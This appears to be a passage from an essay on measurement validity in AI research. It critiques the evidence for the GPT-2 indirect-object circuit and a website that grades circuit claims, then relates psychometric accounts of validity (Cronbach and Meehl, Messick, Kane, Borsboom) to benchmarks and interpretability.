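If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the story. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Inserting the same sentence about John gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The explanation succeeds on *generalisation* here, because it predicted a failure on a kind of sentence it was not based on. The researchers acknowledge that somebody could have found such examples without the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover.

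The other evidence on generalisation is limited. All the sentences come from templates with common English first names. In a first look at the larger GPT-2 Medium, only a few heads directly affected the answer, as in the smaller model, but not all of them attended to the two names. The missing experiment would start with natural text, including stories with more than two people. For other models, researchers could register their predictions in advance, as Bugaud recommends.

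The paper's evidence is weakest on *discriminant validity*. Wang and colleagues also gave the model sequences of random tokens repeated in the same order. Most of the regular, backup and negative name movers affected its predictions on these sequences too, so these heads do more than handle indirect objects. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one of them for identifying indirect objects, share about 78% of their heads.

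The parts of a task-specific mechanism could also serve other tasks. To test this, researchers could ablate the 26 heads and measure another ability, such as matching verbs to subjects, then ablate the circuit for verb matching and measure how well the model chooses names. If ablating each circuit mainly harmed that circuit's own task, the two circuits would be at least partly separate. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation* and look for it in patients with different brain injuries.

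### The Mechanistic Validity project

Mechanistic Validity, a website from May 2026 that names no author, offers a longer list of requirements for claims about circuits. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* sorts 27 criteria under five headings:

- *Construct:* is the claimed mechanism a clearly defined thing?
- *Measurement:* can we trust the instruments?
- *Internal:* does the evidence show that the component causes the behaviour?
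- *External:* does the result hold elsewhere?
- *Interpretive:* does the explanation go further than the evidence?

There are fewer separate questions than criteria. "Task specificity", "specificity" and "selectivity" are all about whether a circuit affects only its own task.

Mechanistic Validity also grades claims, as its *Verdicts* page explains. A claim starts as "proposed" and becomes "causally suggestive" when removing the mechanism changes the behaviour. It is "mechanistically supported" when the mechanism is also sufficient and specific, "triangulated" when independent methods agree, and "validated" when the account is complete within a stated scope. The weakest type of evidence sets the grade, so a lot of causal evidence cannot make up for an unreliable instrument. A claim is "underdetermined" if rival explanations fit equally well and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it.

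Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the indirect-object circuit as causally suggestive and close to the next grade. It correctly points out the missing confidence interval, the lack of tests on other tasks and the narrow range of sentences. But several of its statements do not match the papers it discusses.

The site's most important error is that it twice credits Méloux and colleagues with finding that other circuits explain this task equally well. In the 2025 study that fits this description, they counted rival explanations in small networks that computed logical functions or recognised handwritten digits, and mentioned the indirect-object circuit only as background. They used the task in their later work on unstable circuits, but they say explicitly that instability does not prove that several explanations are equally valid. Rival circuits for this task may well exist, but neither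 paper shows that they do.

The site also describes the 87% as the drop after ablating the circuit, when it is what remains after ablating everything else. It credits the paper with a comparison against random components, which the paper does not contain. It says that Miller and colleagues found scores below 50% under other methods, but their text does not include that figure. It says that nobody had directly patched the path from the duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads, or steered the circuit towards a particular name. Wang and colleagues did patch that path, and reversing the S-inhibition signals is a form of steering. The site says that nobody has reported a comparison between two ways of finding the circuit, then gives an overlap of about 0.61 between them without a source.

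These errors affect the grade. To count as "causally suggestive" under the project's rules, a mechanism must matter more than a random set of components of the same size. Without that comparison, the original paper's evidence would qualify only as "proposed", the grade for a probe result with no intervention. That seems too low for a study that reversed the model's answer by changing two signals, so the project's list of gaps is more useful than its grades.

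The site is also inconsistent about the grades. "Triangulated" ranks above "mechanistically supported" on one page and below it on another. One page describes a network that learned modular arithmetic as "validated", while another says no published paper has reached that level.

Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* also sets a weak standard for calibration, asking only for a comparison with at least one published score. It lists the 87% beside 89.5% for a circuit that completes years and 93% for one that matches verbs to subjects. This ranks the circuits, but nobody knows whether any of them is correct, so the comparison cannot show what a correct circuit would score.

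### Which gaps matter most

Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* argues that researchers should meet the requirements in this order: define what they are looking for, check their instruments, establish the cause, test whether the result generalises, and then word the claim. The order makes sense because some unmet requirements make later evidence impossible to interpret, while others only limit what the researcher can claim.

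Problems with the instrument belong to the first kind. If random sets of 26 heads kept 80% of the logit difference, the 87% would mostly reflect what the procedure leaves intact. Finding the same score in ten other models would not help, because those scores would have the same problem. A failed positive control or a very noisy score also undermines every conclusion that relies on the score.

An uncontrolled confound leaves the cause of an effect uncertain, even though the effect is real. Ablating a head does change the logit difference, but part of that change may come from an unusual replacement value. A lack of evidence on generalisation is less serious, because researchers can limit the claim to GPT-2 Small and the 15 templates. Without discriminant evidence, they can say that the model uses these heads for the task, but should not call them *the* indirect-object circuit, as if the heads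 did nothing else.

The order is not strict, though. A researcher cannot always finish defining the task before choosing the instrument, because the ablation helps determine what the task is. A faulty instrument affects only the evidence that depends on it. The test with an extra "Mary" compares the model's own answers and involves no ablation, so its result would still hold even if the 87% were meaningless. The project's weakest-link rule does not distinguish evidence that depends on a faulty instrument from evidence that doesn't.

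### How often published work meets the requirements

Benchmarks have similar gaps. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other papers usually cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is more than noise.

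More papers, about 78%, defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested. About 37% of all the benchmarks therefore had a contested definition, and another 22% had none. A contested definition is not necessarily a mistake, since people disagree about what terms such as "harmlessness" mean.

Just over half of the papers (53%) gave some evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to. The reviewers used a loose standard for this, also counting arguments that a design captures users' intentions better. About a third of the papers compared their results with a similar benchmark, and about a third with human performance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 after correcting for chance), so small differences between these percentages mean little. The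 review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences.

There is no comparable survey of interpretability papers, although Lin and Liu's small audit of causal assumptions suggests that these papers leave out a lot too. Readers can miss criticism because it often appears years later and elsewhere. Someone who reads only the original paper on the indirect-object circuit will not learn that the 87% depends on the ablation.

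*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes continuous reviewing to address this. It starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Under the proposal, researchers would post replications, failed replications and criticisms on a shared platform at any time. The community would turn what it learns there into guidelines, and an auditing system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

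Such links would probably have exposed the mistaken statement about rival circuits, because anyone could have traced the claim to a paper about other networks. But the proposal is a position paper, so there is no evidence yet that the system works. It would also need many volunteers to keep the records current. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system before researchers have tested it in practice.

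The table gives the least evidence that would meet each requirement, for a benchmark or a circuit, and the claim that this evidence permits.

| Requirement | Minimum evidence | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Correct readings on cases with a known answer, including one where the attribute is present | The instrument can detect this attribute, and its readings have a known meaning in similar cases |
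| Reliability | An interval that includes the choice of questions or prompts, and repeated runs if the output varies | The score is this high, within this margin |
| Baseline separation | The same procedure applied to a random, untrained or trivial alternative, with an interval for the gap | The score is higher than the procedure gives without the attribute |
| Confound control | A test that changes the suspected rival cause and keeps the rest the same | That rival does not explain the result |
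| Generalisation | The same procedure, without retuning, on new cases of every kind the claim mentions | The result also holds for those kinds of case |
| Discriminant validity | A closer match with the named attribute than with its most plausible rival | The score or circuit deserves its specific name |

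## Does meeting the criteria make a measurement valid?

Whether a benchmark that meets all six requirements is valid depends on what validity means, which psychologists have disagreed about for a century. The American professional associations for testing include the proposed use of a score in their definition, so the evidence has to support an interpretation for that use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends this definition because it treats interpretation and use as one idea. Critics of the definition think it merges questions that need separate answers.

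### Four accounts of validity

Psychologists used to validate a test mainly by correlating it with an outside criterion, such as later success in a job. For an attribute like anxiety, no criterion is good enough, since even a psychiatrist's rating is itself a fallible measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing a theory of the attribute instead. The theory predicts what the test should and should not correlate with, and they called this set of relations a *nomological network*.

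In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but almost none with social class or career aims, so ambition now looks like a poor explanation. A test can even become more trustworthy than the criterion psychologists first used to judge it, just as people once judged heat by touch but now trust thermometers more. When a predicted correlation doesn't appear, however, the researcher can't tell whether the test, the other measure or the theory is at fault.

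By the 1990s many psychologists treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate types that could substitute for one another. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined them into a single judgement with six aspects: the content of the test, the processes behind the answers, the structure of the scoring, generalisation, relations with other measures, and consequences. No single kind of evidence is required, but a researcher who leaves one out has to justify the omission.

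According to Messick, a test can go wrong in two main ways. It can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant, such as reading ability in a mathematics test. Harmful consequences count against validity when they come from one of these faults, for example when poor readers miss out on a mathematics course because of the test's wording. An unwelcome result of accurate scores is a problem of social policy instead.

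Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks for an argument that sets out every step from the test answers to the conclusion or decision, and the assumptions behind each step. Validation then means checking whether the argument is complete and its assumptions plausible. More ambitious claims need longer arguments, which can fail in more places. The approach depends on somebody noticing all the assumptions. Messick points out that Kane, in an earlier paper, listed seven assumptions behind a test that placed students in remedial algebra or calculus, but did not ask whether strength in one algebra skill should make up for weakness in another.

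The fourth and simplest account, from *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), is that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because changes in temperature move the mercury, and it did so even when physicists had a mistaken theory of heat. On this account, evidence helps people find out whether a test is valid but is not part of what validity means.

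### One score, four verdicts

Suppose a school wants a mathematics tutor and considers the model that solved 75% of the olympiad problems. Across many models, olympiad scores correlate strongly with other tests of mathematical reasoning and weakly with vocabulary tests, and they stay similar on new problems. But in a trial, pupils learn little from the highest-scoring models because these models skip steps in their explanations. The olympiad scores did not reflect this problem because the answer key checks only final answers. Nobody knows whether the high-scoring models share one ability or reach their answers in unrelated ways.

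| Account | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | The score probably reflects mathematical reasoning | It correlates with what a theory of reasoning predicts, and only weakly with a rival |
| Messick | The score is not valid for choosing a tutor, and "mathematical reasoning" may be too broad a label | The test leaves out explanation, and this omission led to the poor choice |
| Kane | The score supports a claim about new olympiad problems but not about tutoring | The argument breaks at the step from solving problems to teaching |
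| Borsboom and colleagues | Unknown | The correlations do not show that a single attribute exists and causes the scores |

The accounts disagree further if the facts change. If the pupils had learned little because they copied the model's excellent explanations without thinking, Messick would not attribute this to a flaw in the test, but Kane would still reject using the score to choose a tutor. If researchers discovered a shared ability that caused the differences in score, Borsboom and colleagues would call the test valid for that ability, whatever happened in the classroom.

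### What the accounts disagree about

The first three accounts treat validity as a property of an interpretation of the scores, and the fourth treats it as a property of the test. This difference is smaller than it seems, because on the fourth account a test is valid only for a particular attribute. The olympiad, for example, could be valid for problem-solving but not for teaching ability. The accounts disagree more deeply about whether validity is a fact about the test or depends on how good the evidence is.

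*Frankenstein's validity monster* (Borsboom and Wijsen, 2016) separates three questions: whether a test measures the attribute, whether people have good reason to think so, and whether they should use it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, since the causal account defines valid measurement and the argument-based account describes how to show that a claim is justified. If this is right, meeting the six requirements can justify the belief that a benchmark measures reasoning, but can't make that belief true. On a purely evidential account, meeting the requirements could be enough for validity if they cover every assumption behind the claim.

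The second dispute is about consequences. Borsboom and Wijsen argue that benefiting society doesn't make an intelligence test more accurate, nor does accuracy make a harmful use of it acceptable. *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, by Cizek, also separates the meaning of a score from the case for using it. Messick argues instead that values are part of a score's meaning, because a label like "intelligence" carries a judgement and often prompts people to act.

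AI benchmarks give both sides some support. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that developers who use a benchmark to guide training may teach to the test. This consequence changes what later scores mean, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has to consider it. They also ask whether an emphasis on olympiad problems might draw research away from other kinds of reasoning. That could be a serious harm, but it wouldn't make the olympiad scores less accurate.

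The accounts also differ on what correlations can establish. Two scores can correlate only because both reflect general ability. Cronbach and Meehl address this by asking for a whole pattern of correlations that a theory predicts, and they also accept other evidence, such as differences between groups. But their method needs a theory specific enough to make predictions that could turn out false. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that few psychologists follow their advice to quantify validity this way, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown. Theories of what reasoning is in a language model are, if anything, less developed than theories in psychology.

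Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind the answers might provide the most informative evidence. AI researchers are better placed to do this than psychologists, because they can change a model's activations and see how its answers change. But an experiment that shows what causes one model's answers doesn't show that the same attribute explains why another model scored lower.

### Matching the evidence to the claim in AI

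Salaudeen and colleagues reject the idea of a single checklist and start from the claim. They ask how far it goes beyond the measurement and whether the reasoning relies on a construct. For example, a researcher can predict textbook algebra scores directly from olympiad scores, or can argue that the olympiad score reflects mathematical reasoning and that reasoning produces good textbook answers. The first argument needs less evidence but supports only that prediction. The second could support predictions about many other tasks, if the researcher can defend both steps.

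Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane in treating every conclusion as drawn from a measurement together with some assumptions. They recommend that researchers state the conclusion, list conditions that would make it follow, look for evidence for and against each condition, then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. Their article gives conditions for five common inferences.

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
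|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on new items from the same source | The test items did not influence the model, form a random sample and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | The model would do as well on other benchmarks for the task | Results hold across related problems and data, and the metric is informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | The model is this good at the task itself | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data cover it and the metric reflects success |
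| Predictability | No model could do better | The models are diverse, the data plentiful and the relevant features measured |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

The article applies this to ImageNet, a test in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. When another team rebuilt the test with new photographs, models did about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. About a fifth of the original photographs could plausibly have more than one label, although the answer key allowed only one. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images,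 but not about how often they would be wrong elsewhere.

Their other case shows that interpreting a low score also requires an argument. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American children would turn out at age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These scores support the conclusion that such outcomes are hard to predict from the data researchers usually have, but not the stronger conclusion that lives are inherently unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 features each, and later interviews revealed influences that the survey had missed. For example, one child with unexpectedly good grades had strong support from people outside the immediate family.

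*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five questions for measurements inside a model. Is the neuron, feature or circuit the right thing to study? Does the model use the information found there? What does the component do? How do the components depend on one another? Which parts of the explanation stay the same in other conditions or models? The answers all depend on the method of measurement, and a later answer may lead the researcher to revisit an earlier question.

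The questions about what components do and how they are organised go beyond the six requirements. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but permanently damaging it causes only temporary problems. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so that experiment alone would lead us to overestimate the region's role. In another experiment, neuroscientists briefly silenced the relevant brain area in mice that were holding a planned movement in mind. Activity soon recovered when they silenced the area on one side of the brain, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mice had to move. Apparently either side can hold the plan and restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

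Hu and colleagues support their questions with examples from past research. They do not test whether researchers who ask them reach better explanations.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Many cut-offs are conventions, such as 0.7 for a test's reliability or 0.8 for a circuit's stability. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.71 is hardly better than one with 0.69, but only the first meets the cut-off. Higher values are also not always better. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence-test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because intelligence should vary among children of the same age.

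One reply is to derive the standard from the decision at stake. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a benefit if the claim is true and a cost if it is false, and that not acting brings neither. Acting is worthwhile on average when

probability that the claim is true > cost / (benefit + cost)

If the harm from wrongly accepting a claim equals the benefit from rightly accepting it, a probability above 50% that the claim is true is enough to accept it. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, the probability has to exceed 95%. The same evidence may therefore be enough to choose a model for drafting emails but not to declare one safe for controlling a power station. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise say that the consequences of using a score should influence how much evidence people demand.

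This still requires judgement, because people disagree about how serious the consequences are, and no reliability coefficient or p-value directly gives the probability that a claim is true. Fixed cut-offs have one advantage, because a researcher who sets them before the experiment, as Bugaud did, can't relax the standard after seeing the result.

### Passing every check with the wrong instrument

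A benchmark for honesty could meet the criteria and still measure how well a model recognises what graders consider honest. It would pass its positive control if models trained to lie openly got low scores. Its scores could also be repeatable, beat a trivial baseline, hold up on new questions and differ from scores for general ability. The fault would show only in cases where honesty and the graders' approval conflict, and the benchmark might not include any. Højmark and colleagues had to create such conflicts to separate similar motives in OpenAI's models.

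For Borsboom and colleagues, the example shows why validity is different from evidence, since the benchmark never measured honesty, however good the evidence looked. Messick calls validity an evolving property, so on his account it could have been reasonable to judge the benchmark valid at first and change that judgement later. It seems clearer to say the researchers were justified in believing the benchmark was valid, but mistaken.

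Checks still make a mistake less likely, especially if they fail for different reasons. Suppose half of all candidate instruments are wrong, the right ones pass every check, and a wrong one has an even chance of passing each of six checks. If the checks are independent, only one wrong instrument in 64 passes them all, and an instrument that passes has a 98% chance of being right. If all six rely on the same flawed grader, a wrong instrument might pass all of them or none. An instrument that passes all six then has only a 67% chance of being right, the same as if it had passed a single check.

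A sound instrument can also fail a check. A good test given to ten nearly equal models will have low reliability, and a composite score can be sound even if its parts don't correlate. This is one reason to find out why an instrument failed before rejecting it.

### From people to AI models

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people. Psychologists can test thousands of people who are mostly unrelated and have not trained extensively for the test. But there are few AI models, they often share training data and designs, and their developers may train them to do well on the benchmarks.

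If two benchmarks correlate at 0.6 across 50 independent models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75. If the models are so alike that they provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the benchmarks could be almost unrelated or nearly interchangeable.

Another problem is that developers can train a model towards a test, using far more practice problems than any pupil cramming for an exam could attempt. A high score may also not imply the same abilities in a model as in a person. Someone who solves olympiad problems can almost certainly follow a simple argument about everyday objects, but a model that solves them might not. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with earlier critics that researchers should not simply give language models tests designed for people, because it is unclear whether the two kinds of "cognition"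 are comparable.

Freiesleben and Zezulka still think that the methods for validating tests can transfer to AI. Messick would probably have agreed, since he applied his principles to measurements of groups, objects and institutions as well as people. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's view, claiming that a benchmark measures an underlying ability requires a theory that explains the ability and how it relates to others, and test items that sample the behaviour the theory links to it. They add that decades of research on human abilities show how hard these conditions are to meet.

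Only some of the six requirements depend on a population of test-takers. Reliability coefficients, factor analysis and multitrait-multimethod matrices compare many test-takers, so their results describe the models in the sample. Checks against known cases, comparisons with untrained networks, new questions and controlled changes to a prompt can all provide evidence about a single model.

Researchers can also run experiments on models that they could not run on people. They could train two copies of a small model identically, except that one gets extra training on olympiad problems. If its olympiad score rises but its scores on other reasoning tests do not, the gain probably comes from training on that kind of problem rather than from better reasoning. This tests the cause of a score more directly than a correlation across 50 related models, although few researchers could afford to train a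 frontier model twice.
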